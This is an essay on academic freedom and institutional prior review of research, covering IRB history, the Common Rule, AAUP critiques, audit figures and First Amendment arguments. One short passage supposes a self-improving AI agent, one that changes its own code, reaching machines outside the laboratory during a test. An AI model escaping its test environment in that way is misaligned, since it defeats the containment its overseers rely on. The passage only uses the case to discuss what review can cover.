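# Academic freedom and prior review of hazardous AI experiments

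## What prior review is and why academics object to it

Prior review requires researchers to get approval before they begin a study. Universities in many countries require it for research with human subjects. The committee that decides is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and usually a research ethics committee elsewhere. An oncologist with a new drug, or a psychologist whose study depends on misleading volunteers, submits a written plan to the committee and waits for its decision.

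Academics have objected to prior review for decades. Critics say the approval requirement has spread from dangerous medical research to harmless conversation, and that it now amounts to licensing because researchers can't begin an inquiry until a committee permits it. Others want to extend the requirement to computing, where an experiment, such as one with a capable AI system, could harm people with no connection to the university. Both could be right, since review may cover too much research in the fields that have it and be missing from other fields where it would help.

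There are ways to control a risky study without prior review. Under liability, researchers need no permission, but anyone who is hurt can sue, and the researcher or the university pays. Employers enforce misconduct rules, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) prefers to much of what IRBs do. In *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013), an AAUP subcommittee argued that a university can bring charges against a researcher who knowingly treats a risky study as safe, or who should have known it was risky. A third option is notification, where researchers must announce the work before it starts but don't need a committee's consent. US rules on human subjects allow this in a limited case. A federal agency that studies public benefit programs can skip the IRB, but it must put the project on a public list before the research begins.

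Liability and misconduct charges apply only after harm has occurred, which has the advantage of leaving harmless work alone. But they do little for someone who has died or for a victim who cannot trace the source of the damage, and a court cannot collect more than a university has. The case for prior review rests mostly on harms like these.

### How an institutional review board works

The American system of prior review grew out of medical scandals. The best known is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in Black men without treating them. The AAUP also cites a 1963 study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, in which researchers injected live cancer cells into poor patients without their consent. Three physicians had objected that these patients could not give adequate consent, but the study went ahead, and the hospital's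 research committee never reviewed it.

In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*, contains three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own choices and protecting those who are less able to; this principle is the basis for requiring informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

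The Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a federal regulation, turns these principles into procedure. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) reproduces the current text, which requires a board to have at least five members. One must work mainly in science, one must work mainly outside it, and one must have no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in reviewing it. The board can call in outside experts, but they cannot vote.

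A board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Approval normally takes a majority of the members present at a meeting. If the board refuses, it must give the researchers written reasons and a chance to reply. Before approving a study, the board must find that the plan keeps risks to subjects as low as sound design allows, and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also looks at how the researchers choose subjects, protect their privacy and obtain their consent. The board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Federally supported research may not start until the institution has certified the board's approval.

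Many studies never go before the full board. The chair or one experienced member can approve certain types of minimal-risk study alone, though only the full board can refuse one. "Minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. Other research is exempt, meaning that it falls within the regulation's subject but needs no committee approval. This includes ordinary classroom research, taste tests, many surveys and interviews, and harmless experiments such as having adults play an online game. A few of the exemptions still depend on a limited IRB check, usually of the privacy arrangements.

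The Common Rule covers research on living people, so an experiment involving only software normally falls outside it.

The regulation also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. But most universities have sent all their nonexempt human-subjects research to the IRB, whoever pays for it. The AAUP explained in 2013 that universities feared lawsuits from research subjects and depended on federal money. At that time the government funded human-subjects research only at institutions that promised to hold all such research to the same moral standards, whatever its funding. A university could have built a separate system for work without federal funding, but few saw a reason to. Under the 2018 text, institutions have to make this promise only for research that the government conducts or supports, so the Common Rule now leaves the extension to each university.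 A historian or sociologist with no federal money may still have to wait for the board because their university requires it.

### What academic freedom protects

Academic freedom resembles liberal rights such as freedom of speech but does not derive from them, and most of its development took place outside the law. *Academic Freedom* (Levy, 2026), an entry published in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in October, traces the idea to nineteenth-century Germany and then to the twentieth-century United States.

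According to Levy, there is substantial agreement about the core of academic freedom, which has two parts. Individual scholars have the right to research, study and teach according to their own intellectual and professional judgment. Their profession may hold them to standards of method, but nobody may hold them to an orthodoxy about conclusions. Universities, disciplines and departments also have the right to govern themselves in setting those standards. Levy therefore calls academic freedom a "hybrid concept", partly corporate and partly individual.

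People who write about academic freedom tend to emphasize either the individual's freedom or the profession's authority to judge its members. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) emphasizes the individual. Its *Understanding Academic Freedom* describes academics as free from censorship by the administration, outside bodies and colleagues. Fish, in *Versions of Academic Freedom*, quotes the AAUP's founding declaration of 1915, which makes the university teacher answerable primarily to the public and to "the judgment of his own profession". This protects teachers from trustees and deans but lets colleagues judge them. How far colleagues' judgment may go is still disputed. An essay from SAFS, a Canadian society for academic freedom, describes the view that disciplines should set the limits. On this view, a biologist committed to intelligent design has given up real biology,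 and with it the freedom that biologists enjoy. Someone who takes the individual right seriously will want to know who decided what real biology is, and whether they could be wrong.

A faculty-run institutional review board (IRB) can serve the academic profession's freedom and infringe on an individual scholar's in the same decision. The AAUP notes that nearly all of a university board's members are professors. The board therefore looks like scholars governing themselves, except to the scholar whose study it refuses, who sees colleagues stopping research.

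Even the claim to professional self-government is weak here. An anthropologist's proposal may go to a chemist, a nurse and a lawyer working from federal criteria, and their decision is hard to describe as the judgment of the anthropologist's own profession. Still, the AAUP does not object to judgment by colleagues as such. Its remedy for a bad refusal is an appeal to the faculty grievance committee, which is also made up mostly of professors and already hears charges that the administration has violated academic freedom.

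### Four objections

Critics of IRBs usually make several complaints at once. These should be considered separately, because a person can accept one and reject the rest, and because they need different remedies. For example, even a flawless committee would not satisfy someone who thinks that requiring researchers to ask permission is wrong in itself.

Permission is wrong in principle, on this view, however sensible the people who grant it. The AAUP starts from the way governments normally regulate behavior, which is to list what people may not do and leave everything else alone. The Common Rule works the other way round. It lists what is exempt and sends the remainder to a board. A good deal of that remainder is talk. Nobody needs clearance from a moral review board to ask a neighbor about voting preferences while waiting for a bus, and the AAUP sees no reason why the question should need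 clearance once the person asking is a researcher. (Some lawyers go further and argue that such approval is a licensing of speech that the First Amendment forbids.)

This objection seems very strong for interviews. It is weaker where the activity would also need permission outside a university. Someone who stores explosives generally needs a license, even if they are storing them to test a hypothesis. So the strength of the objection depends a lot on what an experiment involves besides asking, reading and writing. The AAUP itself found it plausible that a study should need approval if its methods put subjects at more than minimal risk of physical or psychological harm.

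Another worry is that a review body's work always spreads beyond the risks that led to its creation, even if its scope is right at first. This is usually called mission creep, and the standard example is that IRBs began with medical experiments and came to review interviews and surveys. One plausible cause is that boards hear about it when a study they approved ends in scandal, but mostly don't when they delay harmless studies. Rules that cover everything except a list of exemptions add to the pressure, because any new kind of research falls under review until somebody writes an exemption for it.

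"Always" is too strong, however. Kusterbeck, writing for a clinical readership, reports an analysis of more than a hundred US Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities between 2016 and 2024, which spans the last revision of the Common Rule. The number of exempt studies rose by 259%, and the number of protocols that needed continuing IRB review fell by 44%. These facilities are not universities, and part of the rise could come from more research of the exempt kind. Still, the 44% drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that review requirements only increase.

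The reduction in scope shown in the figures required a federal rule change, which took more than seven years. HHS asked for comments in July 2011, and general compliance with the new rule began in January 2019. HHS may narrow the scope again. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes wider exemptions for certain low-risk research as under consideration, and APLU (2026), an association of public universities, lists the change at the proposed-rule stage, well short of a final rule.

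Academics also fear that reviewers will punish unwelcome ideas. A committee that can refuse a study for its risks can refuse it for its likely conclusions and cite risk as the reason. This can happen without bad faith. Under the Common Rule, boards weigh risk against the importance of the knowledge, and people tend to find knowledge more important when it fits what they already believe. The AAUP saw the danger most clearly in studies that deceive their subjects. Deception is acceptable only if the results are valuable enough, so a board that rules on the deception also has to rule on the value of the research. The AAUP saw a similar difficulty with predictions about society, since one member's beliefs about how people will behave in the future may be entirely idiosyncratic. These arguments show that boards have an opportunity for bias, but whether they act on it is an empirical question.

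The last and most practical objection is that review does not prevent harm. A researcher who is willing to break the rules can get a protocol approved and then ignore it, and the AAUP sees no reason to think that researchers behave decently only because a board makes them. The AAUP also argues that when people disagree over whether a method carries more than minimal risk, either the question has no right answer or nobody yet has the evidence to answer it, and in both cases the board knows no more than the researcher. HHS gave the critics some support in 2011, when it conceded that having someone other than the researcher confirm an exemption "appears to slow research without adding significant protection to subjects".

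That concession covers only low-risk work and shouldn't be extended to drug trials. The argument about borderline cases also overlooks that, although the board may know no more than the researcher, it has less at stake in the answer. At the Brooklyn hospital, three physicians had the relevant knowledge and spoke up beforehand, but there was nobody whose approval was required before the injections began. One case can't show that boards prevent much harm overall, and this is hard to study because a harm that a board prevents leaves no record.

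### The hazard of the experiment and the hazard of the knowledge

So far, "risk" has referred to two different things. The first is the hazard of the experiment, which is the harm that carrying out the work could do to people or systems outside it, whatever the researchers later publish. For example, a computer scientist might write a program that copies itself from machine to machine and test it on a laboratory network that somebody has forgotten to disconnect from the internet. The program could jam strangers' computers within hours.

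Suppose a mathematician, working alone with a pencil, finds a fast way to break a cipher that banks rely on. The work itself harms nobody, but other people who learn the method could use it to read messages or steal money. This is the hazard of the knowledge, the harm that others could do with the findings.

These hazards need very different remedies. Unplugging a cable deals with the self-copying program, and the scientist can still ask the same question, get the same result and publish it. To control the hazard from the cipher, someone must stop the mathematician from discovering the method or telling others about it, and must guess who would use it and for what. The objections about speech and unwelcome ideas are strongest here. The Common Rule largely keeps IRBs from making such judgments, because it instructs them not to count the long-range effects of applying knowledge among a study's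 risks.

Even when review covers only the experiment itself, the reviewers must be competent to judge it. The AAUP wants IRBs to assess the risk that a study's methods pose to its subjects, but not the risk that confidential data will later leak from storage. It argues that board members have no special skill in protecting data and that universities already employ people who do. The same reasoning would apply to a committee of physicians and sociologists deciding whether a test network is isolated.

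Some projects carry both hazards. A self-improving agent is an AI system that acts through tools and changes its own code, training or successor. It might reach machines outside the laboratory during a test, and the published method might show other people how to build one. A reviewer can check the test's network connection without judging whether the method should exist.

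## How human-subjects review spread to interviews and surveys

Human-subjects review began as a condition on medical grants. In February 1966, after abuses in hospitals, the US Public Health Service announced that it would fund research on people only if a committee at the researcher's institution had reviewed the plan first. The Service also funded psychology and sociology, and by December it had extended the requirement to behavioral research. The federal regulations cover research on people in any discipline, which in principle includes a folklorist interviewing a singer. The AAUP remarks that one might have expected the regulations to be narrower, since the federal statute mentions only "biomedical and behavioral research".

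In 1981 HHS issued new rules that narrowed review by exempting most surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior. Under the wording that the Common Rule later adopted, a survey lost its exemption only if the researcher kept the answers in a form that identified respondents and a leak could also expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. The AAUP, which published its first report on IRBs in 1981, says the system provoked relatively few complaints about academic freedom in the years that followed.

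In 1995, HHS advised that researchers should not have the authority to decide that their own studies were exempt. A sociologist with an exempt survey still didn't need a board's approval, but had to submit the project so that someone else could confirm the exemption. The AAUP traces this advice to 1993 newspaper reports about government-sponsored radiation experiments during and after the Second World War. HHS produced no evidence that researchers had been misjudging their exemptions. The exemptions had never covered radiation experiments either, so applying them more strictly would not have stopped those experiments. The advice still had some merit, since a researcher eager to start a study is not the best person to decide whether it needs permission. But it applied to every exempt study, and complaints grew sharply afterward.

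The AAUP (2006) collected examples of how IRBs handled such research. One IRB told a linguist studying a preliterate tribe's language to have the subjects read and sign a consent form. Another told a white doctoral student not to interview Black doctoral students about their careers because the interviews might traumatize them. A board tried to block an English professor's essay about students' experiences of violence, arguing that reading it might distress the students, although the essay named none of them. One university's board tried to deny a master's student her diploma because she had called newspaper executives without approval to ask for publicly available printed material.

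These anecdotes come from researchers and can't show how often boards behaved this way. The comments HHS received in 2011, while it was considering revisions to the Common Rule, are better evidence that the trouble was widespread. More than 1,100 people and organizations replied. The AAUP read 28 of the replies, including those of all the major scholarly associations in the behavioral and social sciences. A very common complaint was that the list of exemptions was far too short, and many associations objected that exemptions themselves needed approval. They also described boards that required a complete list of interview questions in advance and approval for any later change. Those requirements make sense for a drug trial, where a change of dose could hurt someone, but an oral historian usually can't plan every question in advance because later questions depend on earlier answers.

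### Why boards took on more work

In 2005, Gunsalus and colleagues named the problem "mission creep" in *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects*, known in the field as the Illinois White Paper. They borrowed the term from the military, where it describes an operation that outgrows its original objective. They explain the problem mostly through incentives, without assuming that anyone on a board is foolish or power-hungry.

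One cause they named is that the system rewards paperwork. An inspector can easily check whether a consent form is signed, but not whether a board thought hard about a difficult ethical question, so boards put their effort into documents. The linguist's case looks like an example, since signed forms would have completed the file without informing anyone. In a medical example from the AAUP, researchers planning an observational study of treatment for substance abuse spent nearly eighteen months and 17% of their budget getting approval from nine IRBs. Each wording change that one board demanded had to go back to the other eight, and according to the researchers the protocol ended up substantially the same.

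Gunsalus and colleagues also blamed unclear definitions. If nobody knows exactly what counts as research or harm, a cautious board will include doubtful cases. The term "psychological harm" has been especially open to broad interpretation. The American Educational Research Association complained in 2011 that boards had felt encouraged to count boredom, worry, annoyance and guilt. The exemption for surveys depended partly on whether answers could damage somebody's reputation, and almost any answer might do so in some community. The AAUP says administrators read this condition so broadly that any risk of dismay was enough to bring a survey before the board.

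The third cause was fear of sanctions. The federal office that oversees IRBs can halt research across an institution. The University of Texas Medical Branch, for example, had to suspend 300 studies after the office found violations in HIV trials in prisons, according to *Trust, friction and the ethics review* (Research Ethics Review, 2026), a newsletter essay by a member of an Australian ethics committee. A university that has seen this happen elsewhere may reasonably decide to require an unnecessary review of a survey as a precaution, which protects the university but takes up the researcher's time. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026) develops this point into a general economic account of IRBs as bodies with bureaucratic incentives to impose burdens on other people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found important studies that IRBs had delayed for over a year, one of them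 for two and a half years, without any genuine ethical concern.

Universities also chose to extend board review themselves. Nearly 80% of the projects that went before the University of Chicago's social science IRB had private funding, personal funding or none, according to an article that the AAUP cited in 2006. Federal rules did not require a board to approve those projects. Fear of lawsuits was part of the reason universities reviewed them, but the AAUP gives two others. The first is that the government had never explained what alternative it would accept. The second is that a subject's rights can hardly depend on who pays for the study. A university that dropped review for work without federal funding would therefore have to argue that review wasn't morally necessary for federally funded work either, which few administrators wanted to do.

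By 2006, 164 institutions, including Harvard, Princeton and Berkeley, had formally declined to promise the government that they would apply the federal rules to unfunded research. The AAUP had the impression that many of them still applied the rules to it, in some cases perhaps because the faculty didn't know they had a choice. So a change in federal rules may do little to reduce review on a campus where nobody acts on it. By contrast, the AAUP reports that as of 2012, Germany and the Netherlands required ethics review only for clinical medical trials.

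### The AAUP's alternative

Many critics wanted to exempt the social sciences and keep board review for medical research. The AAUP rejected this in 2006 because a study's discipline is a poor guide to its risk. In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to do what they wrongly believed would hurt another person, and such an experiment can arguably do the volunteers serious psychological harm. Some medical research, by contrast, consists entirely of questionnaires. The AAUP proposed to sort research by method. Studies of autonomous adults would be exempt if they used only surveys, interviews or observation in public places. The exemption would carry no conditions, and nobody would need to confirm it.

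By 2013 the AAUP thought this list was too short. It did not cover a researcher who writes to distinguished biologists for their views on teaching evolution, or an anthropologist who lives with the people being studied and joins in what they do. Adding these cases would have worked only until someone thought of another harmless method, so the AAUP looked for the principle behind the list. It proposed exempting research on autonomous adults if the method either imposes no more than minimal risk on them or consists entirely of speech or writing "freely engaged in, between subject and researcher".

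Talking to people is usually a minimal-risk activity, but the AAUP included the second alternative to cover cases such as a journalist whose questions on television ruin the person who answers them. The AAUP had considerable sympathy with the view that the person caused the damage by choosing to answer, but it did not want to depend on that view. Its main objection to reviewing interviews is that the requirement interferes with freedom of speech, and this objection would apply even if an interview did harm.

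The AAUP also argued that boards should ignore damage to reputation or employability, because nobody can responsibly predict how other people will treat a subject years later. Boards would consider only physical and psychological harm. Psychological harm would include conditions such as psychosis, mental impairment and mental illness, which some subjects of LSD tests had suffered, but not embarrassment. The AAUP concedes that if boards ignore social harm, the speech alternative is no longer strictly needed, since free conversation poses no more than minimal risk of the remaining harms. This is probably true of most conversations, but the AAUP offers no evidence for it. An interview with a torture survivor about the torture might be an exception, even if the survivor is an autonomous adult who has agreed to talk.

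The general test also weakens the AAUP's complaint that the Common Rule lists only what is exempt. As the AAUP itself points out, a rule that exempts studies if their risk is minimal excuses the same studies as a rule that requires review only if the risk is more than minimal. The structure of the rules matters a great deal when the exemptions are a list of particular activities, but much less when the exemption is a principle that anyone can apply to a new case.

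The AAUP would let researchers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. It suggested that departments could appoint someone to advise novices and anyone unsure about risk, and said that departments should keep records of their members' research and its effects on subjects. It did not object to universities requiring approval of plans to protect sensitive data, as long as the approval came from computer security experts. Its proposal therefore keeps a little prior review for some interviews, but by those experts instead of a review board.

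Rasmussen (2009) replied to the AAUP's 2006 report in *Problems with Minimal-Risk Research Oversight*, published in a journal of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Rasmussen argued that the AAUP had not shown any threat to academic freedom, and that the departmental review it suggested might protect subjects poorly and would threaten academic freedom in its own way. Rasmussen preferred streamlining IRB review for certain kinds of research.

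The first criticism has some merit. The AAUP showed that boards can stop research because they think little of its value, and it gave examples of silly decisions. But most of its examples involve delay, forms or excessive caution, which can make a researcher's life miserable without restricting what scholars may think or conclude. Still, when a university forbids interviews with Black students because of the interviewer's race, it prevents the researcher from studying part of a question, whatever its motive. That is hard to describe as anything but a restriction on academic freedom.

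Rasmussen's criticism of departmental review seems right. A department's members understand a colleague's methods better than a chemist on the IRB does, but they also compete with that colleague for money and promotion, and may have spent their careers defending the theory that the study would test. However, the AAUP had only suggested that universities might consider departmental review for research without federal money. The criticism doesn't affect its central proposal, which was to exempt surveys and interviews whatever procedure a university adopted.

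### What happened when the rules narrowed

The revised Common Rule, which took effect in January 2019, gave the critics part of what they wanted. It removed oral history, journalism and biography from the definition of research where they focus on the particular people they describe. It increased the number of exempt categories from six to eight. It also ended yearly review for most studies that had qualified for the quicker, one-reviewer procedure, and for studies that had only data analysis left to do. But HHS kept its 1995 advice that researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt, although the regulation doesn't specify who decides.

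The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest integrated health system in the country and audits its research every year, so it can compare review before and after the change. Kusterbeck's figures come from Tsan (2025), *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*. The 259% increase is in the exempt share of active studies, which rose from 6.1% in 2016 to 21.9% in 2024. The number of exempt studies rose somewhat less, from 960 to 3,170, because the total number of studies fell by about 8%. The 44% reduction is in the share of audited studies that needed continuing review, which fell from 83.2% to 46.9%. Tsan's tables don't divide the exempt studies by type, and a hospital system does far less research that consists mainly of interviews than a sociology department does. The tables therefore show that narrowing the rules can cut review a lot,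 but they don't show how much review of interviews has fallen.

Tsan also examined whether subjects were worse off, using five measures.

| Measure | 2016 | 2024 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, unanticipated harms related to the research, per 100 audited studies | 0.39 | 0.78 | Not statistically significant |
| Audited studies that ran without required IRB approval | 0 | 0 | Not statistically significant (one case, in 2023) |
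| Required consent missing | 0.03% | 0.12% | Worse |
| Required permission to use health records missing | 0.56% | 0.85% | Worse |
| Research continued after IRB approval had lapsed | 0 | 2 studies | Worse |

Tsan concluded that the revised rule had reduced the burden on researchers but appeared to impair the protection of subjects. If so, this weakens the critics' case against IRBs, because the extra freedom for researchers left subjects less protected.

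The yearly figures make this conclusion doubtful. Auditors found 29 missing consents among about 89,000 in 2016 and 84 among about 72,000 in 2024. But they found 85 among about 83,000 in 2018, in an audit year that ended almost eight months before the new rule took effect, so nearly all of the increase since 2016 happened under the old rule. They found only twelve cases of research during a lapse in approval in nine years, three of them in 2018. The permissions for health records are the best evidence for Tsan's view, since the rate was higher in every year after the change than in any year before it, although it peaked in 2021 and then fell.

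The Covid-19 pandemic is an obvious rival explanation. In an earlier analysis of data up to 2021, Tsan and a coauthor had thought it largely responsible for similar lapses. Tsan later blamed the revised rule because the problems continued after the pandemic was under control. He wrote in the preprint that the rule had impaired protection, but softened this to "appeared to impair" in the final version. Kolstoe (2025), in a published peer review of the study, was not persuaded that it settled the matter, since such measures also vary with the kinds of research under way. Missing consents come from studies that still require consent, and it isn't clear why exempting other studies would make those researchers more careless, unless the new rules confused everyone for a while.

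The figures on serious harm are only slightly more reassuring for the critics. The rate in 2024 was twice the rate in 2016 but lower than the 1.09 per 100 studies in 2018, and the numbers are so small that a real change in either direction could go unnoticed. The measure also counts only events that an IRB has judged to be serious and related to the research, so harm in an exempt study might never reach a board or be counted. Kolstoe raised this concern when he asked whether ethically problematic studies are now getting past oversight. Rosenfeld (2025), another reviewer of the study, noted that there is still no commonly accepted direct measure of how well oversight protects people.

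In one interview with Kusterbeck, Tsan said that most of the serious, unanticipated harms came from researchers' errors or failure to follow the rules. In some cases the IRB-approved protocol required the researcher to suspend the study, but the researcher continued. The boards in those cases had apparently seen the danger and included the right safeguard, but nobody made sure that the researcher used it, so more review before the study would not have helped.

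Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reports that Molly Klote, then the director of the federal office for human research protections, had arranged for the VA to pay for a staff member to study provisions of the revised rule. But the government dismissed her in July 2025, after six months in the post.

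### The Mudd Code

Some critics think the 2018 revision did too little. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue that IRBs have been in an era of "hyper-protectionism" since about 2020. Several of their cases come from medicine, where nobody disputes that boards belong. Mason, one of the four authors, wanted to study whether a lightning strike permanently alters nerve conduction. Some students who had been struck on a hiking trip would be on campus for a limited time, but the approval never came. Mason also worked with Kim, a law graduate who cannot sense touch or pain. She wanted publications about her condition to use her name, but one IRB insisted on calling her "AA".

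At Rutgers, Jussim and a collaborator were surveying academics about extreme political views when someone complained of "biased" questions. They went through three investigations in six months to prove that they had followed their approved protocol. They suspect that their questions had offended a participant's politics. The boards' side does not appear, and the cases were chosen to illustrate an argument. But if the board's purpose was to respect Kim as a person, her case is hard to defend on any account of what happened.

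Morris and colleagues propose ten principles, which they call the Mudd Code after the auditorium at the University of Southern California where they first presented them:

1. Boards should record their deliberations and open them to the public, live or soon afterwards.
2. They should finish reviews quickly, with three weeks as a suggested standard.
3. Reviewers should sign their comments.
4. Researchers should rate their boards, and the public should see yearly figures on matters such as approval times.
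5. A board should justify every demand by autonomy, beneficence or justice, the principles of the Belmont Report, and state which one applies.
6. Autonomy comes first, so boards should follow a subject's informed preferences whenever possible.
7. Boards should balance risk against the value of discovery, without trying to eliminate it.
8. Practices below a minimal-risk threshold, which each institution defines in advance, are outside the board's mandate.
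9. A board that lacks knowledge of a discipline should consult experts in it.
10. Boards should not re-evaluate science that suitable peers have already reviewed.

They also want a "science advocate" at every meeting to argue for the value of the research, much as a board that reviews research on prisoners must include someone to represent them. A student in Morris's ethics class at Yale suggested the idea.

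Several of these principles would have helped in the cases above. A board that had to cite autonomy, beneficence or justice would have struggled to explain why Kim couldn't use her own name, and a three-week limit might have saved the lightning study. Other principles need more work. The eighth excludes minimal-risk practices from the board's mandate but then entitles them to expedited review, which is a form of board review. The seventh describes scientific discovery as the reason IRBs exist, although Morris and colleagues write earlier in the same article that IRBs exist to assess risks to subjects and to prevent harm without consent. The earlier statement is more accurate historically. The difference matters because a board that exists for discovery would have to treat a refusal as a kind of failure.

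In March 2026 the Academic Freedom Alliance (2026), in *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards*, called mission creep an "ongoing threat to academic freedom" and urged universities to adopt the code and the science advocate. It described IRBs as tribunals without significant accountability that are open to "ideological capture", a charge that needs evidence about how reviewers decide. The endorsement adds more publicity than independent support, because all four of the code's authors sat on the eight-member committee that drafted the statement, which Morris chaired.

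A guest essay in the newsletter of the Good Science Project, *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, backed the statement, and Research Ethics Review answered both that May. Its author accepts much of the case for changing how boards work, including more transparency, faster decisions and more accountability for reviewers. The three-week limit looks unrealistic without a good deal more money, since the author's own committee meets every other month and its fast track takes a month at best. The main disagreement is over scope. Research Ethics Review objects to confining boards to the three Belmont principles, because the Belmont Report itself allows that other principles may be relevant. (The same passage also calls the three "comprehensive", which helps the other side.)

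The dispute is clearest in a case that critics of IRBs like to cite, in which researchers wanted to observe HIV prevention practices in San Francisco bathhouses. They did not want to ask for the operators' consent, because operators who knew about the study might change the rules and spoil the data. The critics treat the board's resistance as obvious overreach. Research Ethics Review argues that the board was doing its job, since men in a bathhouse expect some privacy even there, and the researchers' view of what data they need is only one consideration. This seems right, because covert observation of people's sexual behavior differs from a survey about voting, and a rule that exempted all observation in places open to the public would treat them alike.

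Research Ethics Review would have boards protect much more than the people under study, including the university's reputation, funders' conditions, the broader community and future researchers. A board that may protect the university's reputation can refuse a study because its findings would embarrass the university, without finding any risk to a subject. The paper gives an example of what a narrow remit would miss: questionnaires on online platforms that claim rights over users' data, which might put the researchers' intellectual property at risk. That may well be worth checking, but a university lawyer could do it, and leaving it to an ethics committee would not make the people who answer the questionnaire any safer.

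## The claim that research approval is licensing of speech

Philip Hamburger, an American law professor, objects to requiring researchers to get permission at all, so faster and more sensible boards would not satisfy him. In *The New Censorship* (2004), he argued that the federal rules on IRBs create a licensing system for speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

### Hamburger's argument

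The argument begins with the history of England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when printers needed a licensor's approval to print a book. The Star Chamber, a royal court, divided the licensors' work by subject, and university officials helped license books of divinity, medicine, philosophy and poetry. Licensors could refuse a manuscript, but more often they approved it, sometimes after cutting or changing passages. England ended licensing in 1695. According to Hamburger, when Americans adopted the First Amendment a century later, they understood freedom of the press to mean above all freedom to print without a license.

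American courts now treat licensing as one kind of prior restraint, along with injunctions, which are court orders that can forbid a particular publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid, but a strong enough government interest can overcome the presumption. Hamburger thinks the courts were wrong to group licensing with injunctions. An injunction interferes with one publisher, but licensing makes everyone ask, including people whose work no official would object to, and they get used to the idea that speaking requires permission. He therefore holds that the ban on licensing words is absolute.

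Hamburger then has to show that IRBs license words, because the Common Rule applies to "research", which sounds like conduct. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Hamburger takes this to mean knowledge that someone could put into a widely applicable statement, so whether people need permission depends on what they hope to learn and be able to say. He imagines a history student who wants to read letters between two women in the 1964 campaign for equal voting rights. The student may read the letters out of curiosity, but needs the board's approval to read them for research. (The narrower 2018 definition would probably excuse this student, but a sociologist who read the same letters to learn how political movements recruit might still need at least a ruling that the work was exempt.) The board must also weigh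 the importance of the expected knowledge, much as a licensor judged a manuscript.

Universities accept IRBs largely because federal funding requires them. Hamburger also argues that attaching this requirement to grants does not exempt the government from the First Amendment. Finally, he argues that the dangers of research don't justify licensing, because the law has less restrictive ways to deal with them.

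### Speech and conduct

A more innocent explanation for the definition of research is that it separates research from medical treatment. A doctor who tries an unusual drug on a patient is normally trying to help that patient. A researcher also wants data and may expose the patient to some risk to get it. This conflict of interest is a reason to protect subjects, whatever the researcher later says or publishes. That reason is much less convincing for interviews, because the person answering usually knows that the interviewer wants information and can stop talking.

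Hamburger's standard is very demanding. He says the government may license the handling of monkeys, but may not require a license only when the handling is for scientific research, just as it could not require one only for biblical research. Yet US institutions have committees that review experiments on animals, and Hamburger defers discussion of them in a footnote. If those committees also violate his principle, many people will take that as a reason to doubt the principle.

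John Robertson, a law professor, defended IRBs in several articles. In *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977) and *The Law of Institutional Review Boards* (1979), he accepted that scientists have a constitutional right to research, but argued that the government may regulate research methods that harm others. On this view, the government could not forbid the study of pain, but it could stop a researcher from inflicting pain on people who had not agreed to it. In 1978, the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report similarly concluded that the government could regulate research methods to protect health, order and safety.

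American courts have a test for laws that regulate conduct but also burden expression. It comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Such a law is valid if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
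3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. It restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

Review of an experimental injection seems to meet these conditions. The government wants to keep the drug from hurting the subject, and would want this even if the researcher published nothing. In an interview, however, the harm a board fears is usually distress or embarrassment caused by the questions and answers themselves. To prevent it, the board has to control what people say to each other. When the government's interest is related to suppressing expression, courts apply a much stricter test than O'Brien's. This seems a better argument against reviewing interviews than the one about the definition of research, because it doesn't also count against reviewing injections.

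Richard Epstein, another law professor, shared Hamburger's worry about the reach of IRBs but thought the constitutional case against them rested on "ingenious arguments". In a 2007 article, Epstein wrote that the speech interests in university research, especially biomedical research, are often "tangential" or "incidental" to rules meant mainly to protect health and safety. Hamburger (2007), in *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?*, replied that IRBs protect health and safety mostly by changing what researchers say and print, probably at least 100,000 times a year. He added that the rules treat disturbing questions as a health risk in themselves, so the effect on speech can hardly be incidental.

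Epstein's description fits drug trials, while Hamburger's fits surveys. The figure of 100,000 calls for some caution, because Hamburger thinks that the largest group of changes concerns consent forms and that many of these are small. He replies that consent forms are also a means of control. Instead of refusing a survey it dislikes, a board can require a warning at the top so grim that few people will agree to take part.

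### Conditions on government money

The AAUP took a milder view of IRBs in 2001 than it did later. Its report that year, *Protecting Human Beings*, pointed out that nobody complains when a federal agency has experts judge a proposal's scientific value before funding it, although this is also prior review. The AAUP concluded that the government may likewise ask for assurance that the risks are reasonable. Such a condition does not violate academic freedom, because scholars have no right to federal money without safety conditions. For research without federal money, the AAUP relied on the researcher's professional duty not to harm subjects, which a university may enforce.

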